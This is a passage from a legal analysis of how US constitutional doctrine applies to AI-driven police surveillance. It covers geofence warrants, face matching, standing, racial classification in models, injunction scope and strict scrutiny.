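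Justice Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but rejected the expectation-of-privacy test as unworkable. He would have held that the data was Chatrie's property, a kind of electronic diary left in Google's care.

The Court left open whether the search was reasonable and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the warrant had probable cause and a specific enough description at each of the three steps. The good-faith question also remains open there. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third steps unconstitutional because the warrant let officers decide for themselves whose data to pursue. She noted that the officers had first asked for further data on all 19 people and cut the list only because Google insisted.

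Justice Alito's dissent called the ruling an advisory opinion, since Chatrie would almost certainly lose under the good-faith exception anyway. Google had also moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. On the merits, Alito argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, that the search centered on a public place and that it covered only two hours. Justice Barrett largely joined that part of the dissent. Alito also asked how the majority's rule could protect location data but not bank records or shopping histories, which can be just as revealing, and Kagan largely left this unanswered in her opinion.

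NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees with Alito that the decision will probably do nothing for Chatrie, but considers it important because many other apps collect location data. The decision affected two other geofence cases within a day, when the Court threw out the rulings on June 30 and told the lower courts to reconsider them, as Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026) reported.

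### Searches that begin with a place or a crowd

Like this search, many AI searches process data about everyone in a place before the police know whom they are investigating. EFF points out that Google had to search the accounts of hundreds of millions of users to find 19 phones near the credit union. Kagan mentioned a protest march as one place officers could examine this way.

*Chatrie* does not establish that scanning the faces at a march is a search. Kagan distinguished *United States v. Knotts* (1983) partly because police there had followed a car only on public roads, while phones go with people into homes and doctors' offices. A marcher whose face the police scanned once on a public street would have a weak claim under *Chatrie*. Her claim would be much stronger if they ran her face through months of stored footage from thousands of cameras, because the result would start to resemble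 Chatrie's location log. Paul Weiss, a law firm that advises technology companies, expects litigation over whether the ruling covers facial recognition.

License plate readers are the best guide so far, and the courts are divided on them. These cameras, many made by Flock Safety, record passing cars in a database that police can search. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence in a methamphetamine case on October 1. A deputy had searched the database mainly because the driver had a California plate, and found about 50 sightings of her car in several states over a month.

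A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in September. Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), a post by the law professor Orin Kerr, describes how police investigating two kidnappings obtained four photographs of the defendant's car from each of two cities. The court thought these were too few to reconstruct his movements. The difference in quantity makes the two outcomes easier to reconcile, but that reasoning fits poorly with Kagan's view that quantity does not matter.

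In November, *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) described the recent federal and state cases as turning against the cameras. Two weeks later, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reported that an Alabama judge had found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. The judge said the cameras give only a snapshot of a car on a public road, and that he could not speculate about what Flock's system might do later. It is too early to call a trend. An appeal over the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, may be more informative than any of these rulings, because it should go to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case.

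If a court decides that police conducted a search, they need a warrant, and it is still unsettled whether a warrant can be valid when there is no suspect. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that geofence warrants were "categorically prohibited". In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi ruled that warrants for the data of every phone near a cell tower were also unconstitutional, Smalley reports. Under this reasoning, police could not search a crowd's data to find a murderer even with a warrant and a compelling reason, whereas strict scrutiny might allow it.

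The government argued in *Chatrie* that probable cause to believe Google had useful data was enough to justify a search. If the courts accept that argument, almost any serious crime near a crowd would justify one. The requirement of a specific description somewhat resembles narrow tailoring, and Kagan quoted an older case under which a search must be "carefully tailored to its justifications". But the magistrate compares the search with the grounds for suspicion, and the police do not have to show that no less intrusive method would work.

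Police can also act without a warrant in an emergency, an exception the Court expressly preserved in *Chatrie*. *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) suggests how this exception might apply to crowds. The Court struck down roadblocks that stopped cars without suspicion to look for drugs, but said it would almost certainly allow a suitably tailored roadblock to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or catch a dangerous criminal fleeing by a known route.

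### The uncertain right to informational privacy

Some privacy complaints have little to do with searches. A person may willingly give an agency information and later object to how the agency uses it. The Supreme Court came close to recognizing a right against such use in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977). New York required doctors to report prescriptions for certain dangerous drugs and kept the patients' names in a computer. A trial court struck down the requirement because the state had not proved it needed the names.

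The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It acknowledged an interest in avoiding disclosure of personal matters, but held that a state may try a reasonable measure without first proving it necessary. The Court also relied on the precautions protecting the data, including a locked storage area and criminal penalties for leaks. It noted the danger of large computerized data banks but did not say what test a system with weaker precautions would have to pass.

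In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court again declined to decide whether the Constitution protects a right to informational privacy. Scientists and other contract workers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had objected to background checks that included questions about drug treatment. The Court assumed that the right existed but ruled for the government, because the questions were reasonable and a federal law restricted disclosure of the answers. It expressly rejected the idea that the government had to use the least restrictive means. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that there is no constitutional right to informational privacy.

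With so little guidance, the federal appeals courts have developed different tests.

| Appeals court | When it protects personal information | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | When the information is intimate, such as medical records | That its need outweighs the intrusion, after weighing seven factors that include safeguards and potential harm |
| Sixth Circuit | Only when disclosure threatens another fundamental right | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring |
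| Tenth Circuit, in its older cases | When a person legitimately expects privacy | A compelling interest and the least intrusive means |
| D.C. Circuit | It has expressed "grave doubts" that the right exists | A sufficient reason, if there is a right at all |

In *Kallstrom v. City of Columbus* (1998), the Sixth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a privacy claim because the disclosure put police officers' lives at risk. The city had given the personnel files of undercover officers, including home addresses and relatives' names, to lawyers for members of a violent gang the officers had testified against. The court found that the release was not narrowly tailored. Few people in a police or welfare database could show a comparable danger. The Tenth Circuit's wording is more favorable to them, but it is hard to reconcile with *NASA v. Nelson*, and in *Leiser v. Moore* (2018) the Tenth Circuit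 itself treated the scope of the right as unsettled.

### State constitutions

State constitutions can protect privacy more than the federal one does, and a few do so explicitly. Montana's 1972 constitution provides that the right of individual privacy "shall not be infringed without the showing of a compelling state interest". Hawaii adopted nearly the same words in 1978. Montana's clause does not mention tailoring, but the state's Supreme Court added that requirement in *Armstrong v. State* (1999), an abortion case. People in Montana can therefore get something close to strict scrutiny of a privacy claim without showing a burden on speech. Legislatures could write a similar test into a statute.

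In police cases, the clause has worked differently from what its wording suggests. In *State v. Siegal* (1997), officers had used a thermal imager to look for heat from indoor marijuana growing. The Montana court held that this was a search, four years before the US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about homes. The Montana court accepted that enforcing the criminal law is a compelling interest, but said the police still had to meet the ordinary requirements of probable cause and a warrant. The government thus meets the compelling-interest requirement easily, and most of the extra protection comes from a broader definition of a search.

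That broader idea can change what police may do. In *State v. Goetz* (2008), the court held that police need a warrant to have an informant secretly record a face-to-face conversation in a private setting. Federal law requires no warrant for this. The court has also treated a drug dog's sniff of a vehicle as a search, though in *State v. Tackitt* (2003) it required only specific suspicion, not a warrant. In 2022 Montana voters added electronic data and communications to the constitution's separate clause on searches.

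Montana's privacy cases mostly concern private places and conversations. Someone whose face the police scanned on a street in Missoula would first have to persuade the court that she reasonably expected privacy there, just as she would in federal court. If she failed, the state would not have to show a compelling interest. A complaint about a long-term database of people's movements would fit the precedents better.

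California voters also added privacy to their constitution in 1972, but the text did not mention a compelling interest. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), which concerned drug tests for college athletes, the state's Supreme Court required a person to show a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion. The court then usually weighs the invasion against the reasons for it, and treats less intrusive alternatives as one consideration. It reserves the compelling-interest test for obvious invasions of interests fundamental to personal autonomy. In *Lewis v. Superior Court* (2017), the court used the weighing approach to uphold the state medical board's warrantless search of a prescription database much like the one in *Whalen*.

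Surveillance of political speech gets stricter treatment in California. In *White v. Davis* (1975), a professor sued over Los Angeles police officers who had posed as students at UCLA and kept records of class discussions. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed and required the police to show a compelling interest, citing both the new privacy clause and freedom of speech. *Hill* left that decision in place but attributed the stricter test largely to the threat to speech and association. A Californian who objects to face scanning at a political meeting could therefore rely on *White*, but a court would probably apply a balancing test if a shopper objected to being scanned on the street.

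## When the people affected are not identified

A person can use these tests only if a court agrees to hear her case, and most people whose faces a system scans in a crowd never find out that it happened. Someone who does find out may not belong to a group the Constitution specially protects. If she sues and wins anyway, the judge's order may protect only her.

### Standing to challenge surveillance

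The law of standing in surveillance cases starts with *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After the 1967 riots in Detroit, the Army began collecting reports on public activities that it thought could turn disorderly and storing them in a computer data bank in Maryland. Most of the information came from newspapers and other publications, though agents also went to open meetings and noted who spoke. Activists sued, relying on a magazine article for their facts.

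The Supreme Court ruled against the activists five to four. It held that a chilling effect from the mere existence of a surveillance program is not enough, and that they needed to show "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". The Court said that the government had regulated, prohibited or compelled something in earlier cases such as *Lamont*, but that the Army had done none of this to the activists.

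Their lawyer also hurt their case by telling the trial judge that his clients were not "cowed and chilled" themselves but represented millions of less courageous Americans. The Court replied in a footnote that people cannot sue over injuries to others. This rule is hard for challengers to satisfy, because their willingness to sue the Army suggests that it has not frightened them into silence.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made standing harder still. A 2008 law let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause for each target. Lawyers, human rights groups and media organizations with contacts overseas sued the day it was enacted. The Court, again divided five to four, said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on five guesses:

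- The government would target their foreign contacts.
- It would use this law and not some other power.
- The special surveillance court would approve.
- The interception would succeed.
- It would pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations.

Some of the plaintiffs had started avoiding phone calls or planned to travel to meet people in person. The Court held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certain enough. It acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but said the plaintiffs had not shown that either. It also rejected the idea that the government could settle whether they had standing by telling a judge privately whom it was watching, since the judge's ruling might then tip off a terrorist.

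A marcher who suspects that the police secretly use face matching has a similar problem. She would have to show that they will use it at her next march, that a camera will capture her face well enough, and that they will use the program she is challenging rather than, for example, send photographs to a state agency that has its own software. An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026) calls this a closed loop, in which nobody can challenge surveillance without proof, and the government keeps the proof secret. In *Clapper*, the Court answered that a lack of possible plaintiffs is no reason to find standing, and that the government would have to notify people before using intercepted material against them in legal proceedings. Most marchers will never be prosecuted, so such notice would rarely reach them.

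People can more easily prove that a surveillance program affects them when it covers everyone. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court for New York allowed a challenge to the government's bulk collection of phone records because a leaked order showed that the program covered all the customers of a Verizon company that served the ACLU. Similarly, a city that admits to scanning every face at an intersection would have trouble denying that it scans a woman who walks through the intersection on her way to work. Targeted surveillance may be more troubling, but it is harder to challenge because an outsider cannot tell whom officials have chosen.

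Even people who can prove they were scanned may be unable to show an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, using only first and last names. It placed alerts in the files of 8,185 people in the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue for damages over the inaccurate alerts, but that the other 6,332 could not, because an alert that stayed in the company's files had not harmed them. Government lawyers could argue that a false match is likewise harmless if no officer acted on it. The comparison is imperfect, since TransUnion was a private company that had broken a statute, and the Court said that violations of constitutional rights such as free speech can be injuries in themselves. An unlawful search would also be an injury,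 whether or not the police found anything.

### What *First Choice* changed

In *First Choice v. Davenport*, decided unanimously on April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court was much more willing to treat a chilling effect as an injury. First Choice runs five religious pregnancy centers in New Jersey that do not provide abortions. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision*, the state's attorney general had subpoenaed the names, phone numbers, addresses and workplaces of its donors, except those who gave through one webpage. The lower courts held that First Choice had not suffered an injury because no court had yet ordered it to comply.

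The Supreme Court reversed because the demand was already discouraging people from giving. Several donors had said they would have been less likely to contribute if they had known the state might learn their names. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (McDonnell, 2026), an analysis by a lawyer whose organization filed a brief for First Choice, describes Justice Gorsuch's answers to the state's arguments. The fact that the subpoena spared some donors did not matter, because the question was whether the state had burdened the group's rights at all, not how badly. The attorney general's promise to keep the names confidential did not help either, and Gorsuch asked whether the same promise would have let Alabama win the NAACP case.

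This reasoning fits some AI surveillance well. If the police pointed a face-matching camera at the door of a tenants' union and members started staying home, the union could offer statements from those members, much as First Choice did from its donors. A police promise never to publish the list of people identified should make no difference. In *First Choice*, the Court allowed judges to draw commonsense inferences about how other people would react, whereas in *Clapper* it gave almost no weight to claims that other people were afraid to talk to the plaintiffs. The unions in *UAW v. State Department* relied on *First Choice* for this reason.

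But the Court did not overrule *Laird*. McDonnell notes that the Court distinguished it because the attorney general had "targeted First Choice for investigation". He had also ordered the group to hand something over, and camera surveillance involves no such order. Under that distinction, the tenants' union would have a reasonable claim because the police chose to watch it in particular, but people who merely avoid downtown because it has many cameras would probably still lose.

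*First Choice* does very little for people who never learn that officials scanned them, because a secret scan cannot deter anyone. The injury in that case began when the group received the subpoena. Officials who make no demand and leave no trace can avoid causing the chill the Court recognized, though someone who later learns of the scan could still claim an unlawful search. This gives agencies a perverse incentive to collect names secretly rather than ask for them. Standing also only allows a challenger to bring a case. First Choice was back before the trial judge in June asking for an injunction, according to the caption of a brief from Alliance Defending Freedom (2026).

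People can sometimes sue despite *Laird* when officials do more than watch. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* (Valeska, 2021) describes how later courts narrowed the decision when the government shared what it had collected. In *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting v. Tate* (1975), the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and New Jersey, let protesters sue after the police had disclosed on national television the names of some people in their files. A person should likewise have standing if a flag leads to them losing a job, being turned back at a border or being held in a police car for an hour.

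The difficulty is connecting the consequence to the flag. The *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) in *Hilton v. Mullin*, filed by people who observed immigration enforcement in Maine, says that an agent also made records on other observers at the scene. The plaintiffs learned this only because a judge had allowed them to demand documents and testimony. In July 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, and three individuals sued over what they say is a secret federal policy of keeping such records. EPIC's *Privacy Rights Advocates Challenge Trump-Vance Administration's Secret Tracking of People* (2026) alleges that the policy covers people engaged in activity that the First Amendment protects. If the government denies that the policy exists, these plaintiffs will need evidence from their own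 experience before they can get any from the government's files.

A challenger who can show discrimination does not need to prove a chilling effect. After the September 11 attacks, the New York police monitored mosques, shops and student groups in New Jersey, and the people affected found out because the Associated Press published internal documents. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), the Third Circuit held that singling people out for surveillance because they are Muslim is itself an injury. The court also explained that discrimination can be intentional without hostility, so officers who sincerely wanted to prevent terrorism had still discriminated on purpose if they would not have watched the same people had those people not been Muslim.

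### When a model uses race

Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, courts apply strict scrutiny when the government classifies people by race, but not when a neutral rule happens to affect one race more. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the District of Columbia police had failed a verbal skills test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not subject the test to strict scrutiny. The applicants had to show that officials intended to discriminate.

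*Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) defined intent narrowly. Massachusetts gave military veterans preference for state jobs, and more than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Legislators obviously knew the preference would mostly help men. But the Court held that discriminatory intent required them to have acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it, and upheld the preference. *Feeney* concerned sex discrimination, which gets intermediate scrutiny, but the same definition of intent applies to race.

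Under these rules, a police department that buys face-matching software knowing that it misidentifies Black women more often has not necessarily discriminated in the constitutional sense, because it may have wanted the cheapest or fastest product. Software has no purpose of its own, so a judge would look at what the people who designed, bought and kept using it knew and wanted. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) lists relevant evidence, including a pattern of past discrimination and unexplained departures from normal procedure. Skipping the usual testing only for software planned for use in one neighborhood would be such a departure if the department could not explain it.

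The case for strict scrutiny is much easier to make when race is an input. If a program that scores people's risk of violence has a field for race, the government is classifying by race, and strict scrutiny should apply no matter how little the field affects the score. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Supreme Court required strict scrutiny of a policy of separating new prisoners by race for up to 60 days, even though the state said the policy treated every race the same.

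Descriptions of suspects are a partial exception. In 1992 a woman in Oneonta, New York, told the police that a young Black man had attacked her, and officers questioned more than 200 people of color in and around the town. The federal appeals court for New York ruled in *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000) that acting on her description was not a racial classification. A detective who filters a photo gallery by race because a witness described the robber's race would probably have the same defense. Without the filter, a face-matching program may respond to features that correlate with race, but a court would probably treat it as neutral because it compares individual faces rather than sorting them by race.

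Race can influence a model's results even when it is left out of the model, because a person's address in a segregated city can indicate their race. If officials deliberately use address as a stand-in for race, courts should treat that as intentional discrimination. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma rule that excused people from a literacy test for voting if their ancestors could vote before 1866. The rule never mentioned race, but almost no Black residents could qualify.

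In the more common case, a program learns from old arrest records that a person's address predicts arrests. Nobody selected address because of race, so *Davis* and *Feeney* point toward rational-basis review. The hardest cases arise when an agency keeps using address after an audit shows that it adds very little accuracy but sharply raises scores for Black residents. Under *Feeney*, knowing about the effect is not the same as intending it, but it is evidence of intent, and it is more persuasive if the agency could have removed the variable with almost no loss of accuracy.

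Hobart goes further and argues that using a biased system can itself be disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone worse because of a trait such as race. The argument is strong when a test shows that a person's score would have been lower if she were white and otherwise the same. The agency is then treating her differently because of her race, whatever it intended, and *Hassan* supports the view that good motives are no defense. The argument is weaker for unequal error rates. A program that applies the same procedure to every face but makes more mistakes on some closely resembles the police test in *Davis*. For Hobart's argument to succeed there, courts would have to treat continued use of a system with known errors as a choice to discriminate, and *Feeney* makes that difficult.

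The same rules can restrict attempts to fix the problem. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, even though the universities wanted to help minority applicants. It reasoned that because places were limited, an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others. The decision leaves little doubt that a benign purpose does not lower the level of review.

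A face-matching program might, at the same threshold, make one false match per 10,000 comparisons for Black faces and one per 100,000 for white faces. The police could correct this difference in several ways.

| Correction | How it uses race | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Set a higher threshold for Black faces only | Assigns each person a race and treats them accordingly | Strict scrutiny |
| Raise the threshold for everyone until the Black rate falls to one per 100,000 | Measures results by race, but applies one rule to all | Probably rational-basis review |
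| Retrain the program on more photographs of Black people | Chooses training data by race, but applies one model to all | Unsettled, though probably not strict scrutiny |
| Audit the program's errors by race | Records race, but decides nothing about anyone | Probably rational-basis review |

Separate thresholds would cause fewer missed matches than a single higher threshold for everyone. But because the police could use the single threshold, they would have trouble proving that they needed to classify people by race.

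The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the law allows many ways of taking race into account when designing a model, because removing an unfair disadvantage is not the same as granting a preference. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case under a federal statute, offers some support. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had scored well. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, but said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races before they give it. This suggests that correcting a model before using it is legally safer than changing its results afterward.

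Courts have so far mostly rejected one argument opponents may raise, that even a neutral correction is unlawful if its goal is racial. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit upheld a selective high school's new admissions criteria, which did not consider applicants' race but were meant in part to increase diversity. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024, over a dissent by Justices Alito and Thomas. Reducing false matches should be easier to defend than changing who gets into a school, because nobody is entitled to be misidentified less often than someone else.

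### Groups that exist only in a model

Sandra Wachter, a scholar of law and technology at Oxford, argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that many people whom algorithms disadvantage share no trait that the law recognizes. Algorithms may group people by whether they own a dog or how they move a computer mouse, and these groups need not correspond to any race or sex. Discrimination law in North America and Europe therefore mostly doesn't protect them. Wachter thinks they deserve protection anyway, because people who don't know that a group exists or what put them in it can't in practice leave it, just as they usually can't change their race.

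US courts would probably not apply strict scrutiny on this basis. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court refused to apply it for people living in poorer school districts, whom it called a "large, diverse, and amorphous class". That description would also fit the residents of the city blocks that a policing program ranks highest in a given week. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Court declined to give people with intellectual disabilities heightened protection, partly because it saw no principled way to then deny it to other groups that asked for it.

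Another objection is that every tax bracket and parking rule puts people into groups, and a government could not function if it had to show a compelling interest for each one. Race gets strict scrutiny largely because of a long history of abuse and political exclusion, and people grouped by similar mouse movements have no such shared history. Wachter would probably answer that people who don't know they have been grouped can't build a political movement or even notice that they are losing. That seems right, but it supports requiring agencies to disclose how they sort people more than it supports applying strict scrutiny to every grouping.

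*Cleburne* does leave such groups some protection. The Court struck down the Texas city's permit requirement for a group home because, even under rational-basis review, it could find no reason for the requirement except prejudice. An agency that could give no reason for using a variable might also lose, though agencies can nearly always point to a correlation. Some algorithmic groups can also rely on existing First Amendment law. If a program's highest scores turn out to belong mostly to people who attended protests, for example, those people can bring a First Amendment claim without showing that they belong to a protected class.

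### Whom a court order can protect

Someone who has shown that officials violated her rights must separately show that she needs a court order to stop them from doing it again. Los Angeles police choked Adolph Lyons during a traffic stop in 1976. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not an order restricting chokeholds, because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. Justice Kavanaugh relied on *Lyons* in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025), when the Court lifted limits on immigration stops in the Los Angeles area. A regular marcher in a city that scans every march has a better argument than Lyons did, because police will almost certainly scan her again, but a person scanned at the only protest she ever attended does not.

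*Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025) then limits whom the court's order can cover. Three federal judges had barred the government from enforcing President Trump's executive order restricting birthright citizenship against anyone in the country. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal courts probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. It narrowed the injunctions to what was needed to give each plaintiff with standing complete relief. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, notes that complete relief is the maximum, so a judge may grant less.

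Complete relief for one person can benefit many others. Justice Barrett's majority opinion gave the example of someone who sues a neighbor for playing loud music at night. The judge can only order the neighbor to turn it down, which makes the street quieter for everyone. A camera that scans a crowd is similar because it has to process a face before it can tell whose it is. To exempt only the plaintiff, the police would have to store a template of her face and compare every passerby with it, so they would still be scanning her face, which she sued to prevent.

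This gives a plaintiff a good argument for shutting a system off at demonstrations, even after *CASA*. Government lawyers might respond that the police could scan her and instantly delete the result. Deletion comes too late if the scan itself was the violation, but it may be complete relief if the violation was keeping her name on a list.

Surveillance that starts with names is different, because an agency that searches social media by account could easily skip the accounts of a few plaintiffs and keep searching everyone else's. A union could ask for an order covering all its members, but the agency would need to know who they are to comply. The union might therefore have to hand over the kind of membership list that the NAACP went to the Supreme Court to protect.

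The main alternative is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If the judge certifies the class, the order protects all of them. Bernabe (2026), in *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and the Future of Nationwide Injunctions*, thinks the decision may even have opened the way to more nationwide relief, through class actions and claims that only a broad injunction can give the plaintiffs complete relief. Chandler's *Trump v CASA* recounts that a federal judge in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class in a birthright citizenship case less than two weeks after the decision. Stanford Law School's *Trump v. CASA and the Future of the Universal Injunction* adds that the Court did not revisit judges' power to protect a proposed class temporarily before certifying it.

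Class actions work well for people who have not been identified. Under the federal rule for classes that seek an injunction, the government must have acted on grounds that apply to the class generally, and the judge does not have to notify each member. In *Shelton v. Bledsoe* (2015), a prison case, the Third Circuit held that such a class can go forward even if there is no way to identify all its members. A class of everyone whose face the police scan at demonstrations in a city could therefore qualify even if nobody knows their names.

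The members of a class must also share a question that one answer can resolve. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women failed this test because local managers had decided pay and promotion in their own ways. Software can make the requirement easier to meet, since the same program processes everyone with the same threshold. But if each officer decides when to scan someone with a phone, the case more closely resembles *Wal-Mart*. Vladeck points out in *What Does the Birthright Citizenship Ruling Portend?* that class actions are harder to bring than ordinary suits and that states and organizations cannot serve as class plaintiffs. An advocacy group would still need to find an individual who has standing and is willing to be a named plaintiff.

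Challengers can also use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a judge to set aside a federal agency's policy, which would help everyone the policy affects. *CASA* left that option in place. The Act does not cover city police departments, and challengers must first identify a final agency decision, which is difficult when the policy is secret.

Even a broad order is hard to enforce if officers have to recognize the people it protects. During the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon, a federal judge barred federal officers from using force to disperse journalists and legal observers. The order in *Index Newspapers v. U.S. Marshals Service* listed signs that officers could look for, such as press passes and professional camera equipment, and excused unintentional violations involving people who displayed none of them. Ordinary marchers carry no such identification, so an officer ordered not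 to scan "the plaintiffs" could not pick them out of a crowd of thousands. The plaintiffs also could not tell whether the officer had scanned them.

Judges can reduce this problem by regulating the system instead of each encounter. They could order a department to disable face matching at demonstrations and to log every search, including its time, place and stated purpose. A lawyer could then check for violations without knowing who was in the crowd. Under *CASA*, however, a plaintiff who does not represent a class would have to show that a narrower order could not give her complete relief.

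## Showing a compelling interest

Once someone with standing has shown a burden that calls for strict scrutiny, the government must say what it was trying to achieve and prove that this interest was compelling. A police department looking for a dangerous person can usually do this, but an agency that only wanted to save staff time usually can't. An agency that bought software without recording a reason may have trouble even if its lawyers later offer a good one.

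### Aims that usually pass and aims that usually fail

Preventing violence and protecting national security almost always count as compelling interests. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), reporters argued that the government needed a compelling reason to make them tell grand juries about their sources. The Supreme Court ruled against them and added that, even under their test, stopping the drug trade, attempts to assassinate the president and violent disorder would be compelling reasons.

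The list of compelling interests is much shorter when the government classifies people by race. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority counted only two that the Court had accepted: avoiding imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. Solving crimes is not one of them, so a police department that used race as an input to a risk score would find it very hard to show a compelling interest.

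Administrative convenience is usually not a compelling interest. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the armed forces automatically treated a serviceman's wife as his dependent but made a servicewoman prove that she provided more than half of her husband's support. The government said the rule saved paperwork. Four justices applied strict scrutiny and rejected that reason, though the Court later settled on intermediate scrutiny for sex discrimination. Saving money is usually not a compelling interest either. In *Shapiro*, the Court rejected the states' argument that they needed to hold down welfare costs.

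Fraud control may or may not count as a compelling interest, depending partly on the evidence. In *Sherbert*, South Carolina argued that people might pretend to have religious objections to Saturday work. Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA* explains that the Supreme Court dismissed this as a bare assertion and said that, even with proof of a danger, the state would have to show that no other rule could prevent the fraud without burdening religion. A benefits agency would have a stronger case if it could document a ring of people filing claims under stolen identities.

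### The purpose officials had when they acted

Under strict scrutiny, the government must defend its action with the reason officials actually had, whereas under rational-basis review it can win with a reason that nobody thought of until the lawsuit. In *Shaw v. Hunt* (1996), North Carolina defended a long, thin congressional district drawn to have a Black majority. One of its three justifications was that the district would help remedy past discrimination. The state relied on reports by a historian and a social scientist, but legislators had not seen those reports when they approved the map, according to LexPlug's *Shaw v. Hunt*, a summary for law students. The Court rejected all three justifications by five votes to four.

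The rule also applies to speech and religion. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), which concerned a football coach who prayed on the field after games, the Court said that a reason for interfering with First Amendment rights must be genuine and not invented for the lawsuit.

The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports that courts reviewing race-based laws look at legislative findings, testimony and floor speeches, and generally disregard statements officials made later. Police software seldom has such a record. A department's lawyers would have to rely on documents such as the purchase request, a grant application or the written policy on who may use the system. If the only reason given in the purchase request is a vendor discount, the chief will have a hard time convincing a judge two years later that the aim was to prevent mass shootings.

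Officials can write "to prevent violence" on every form, so a judge should compare the stated purpose with what officers did. If the officers searched mostly for people with unpaid fines, the form is weak evidence of their purpose.

### A real problem, stated specifically

The aim must also address a real problem. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, arguing that the games made children aggressive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) required the state to identify an "actual problem" and struck the law down. The state's studies showed at most a correlation with very small effects, such as children feeling more aggressive for a few minutes after playing. The main researcher had admitted that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television and also appeared in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons.

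In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that ambiguous proof was not enough, because the state bore the risk of uncertainty. Justice Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but he wanted the Court to be more cautious about new technology, whose effects might become clear only with time. Scalia replied that if Alito was unsure whether video games differed from other media, the state had not met the test. An agency that says its AI system is too new to evaluate would probably fail strict scrutiny for the same reason.

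The aim must also be specific enough for a judge to tell whether the government is achieving it. In *SFFA v. Harvard*, the universities' aims included training future leaders and promoting a robust marketplace of ideas. A court could not measure these aims well enough to review them, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023). The Supreme Court contrasted them with the prison cases, where a judge can ask whether temporarily separating inmates by race will prevent injuries. By that standard, "building confidence in public safety" is too vague, while "reducing shootings at the bus station, where there were six last year" is specific enough.

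A court also cannot judge how far the government needed to go if the government's aim is vague. In *Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a city plan that reserved 30 percent of the value of construction contracts for minority-owned businesses. The city had relied on a general claim of past discrimination in the construction industry, which gave no basis for deciding how large the reserved share should be. *SFFA* and *Croson* both concerned race, however, and courts may accept less precision when the burden is on speech or association.

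A program that misses obvious cases gives a court reason to doubt that the stated aim is the real one. California did not restrict violent cartoons, and it let any parent, aunt or uncle buy a child the games it called dangerous. The Court thought this was enough to defeat the law, because it suggested that the state just disliked video games. If the police say they scan rallies to find violent offenders but never scan the streets around the bars where most of the city's assaults happen, a judge may likewise suspect that the rallies are the real target. Fallon gives a second reason for the rule, which applies even if nobody had a bad motive: the government should not infringe a right when doing so will predictably fail to achieve its aim.

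The government does not have to solve a whole problem at once. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, even though the candidates' committees could ask and the candidates could write thank-you notes. Similarly, testing face matching in one district first should not count against a department that can explain why it started there.

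### How broadly to describe the aim

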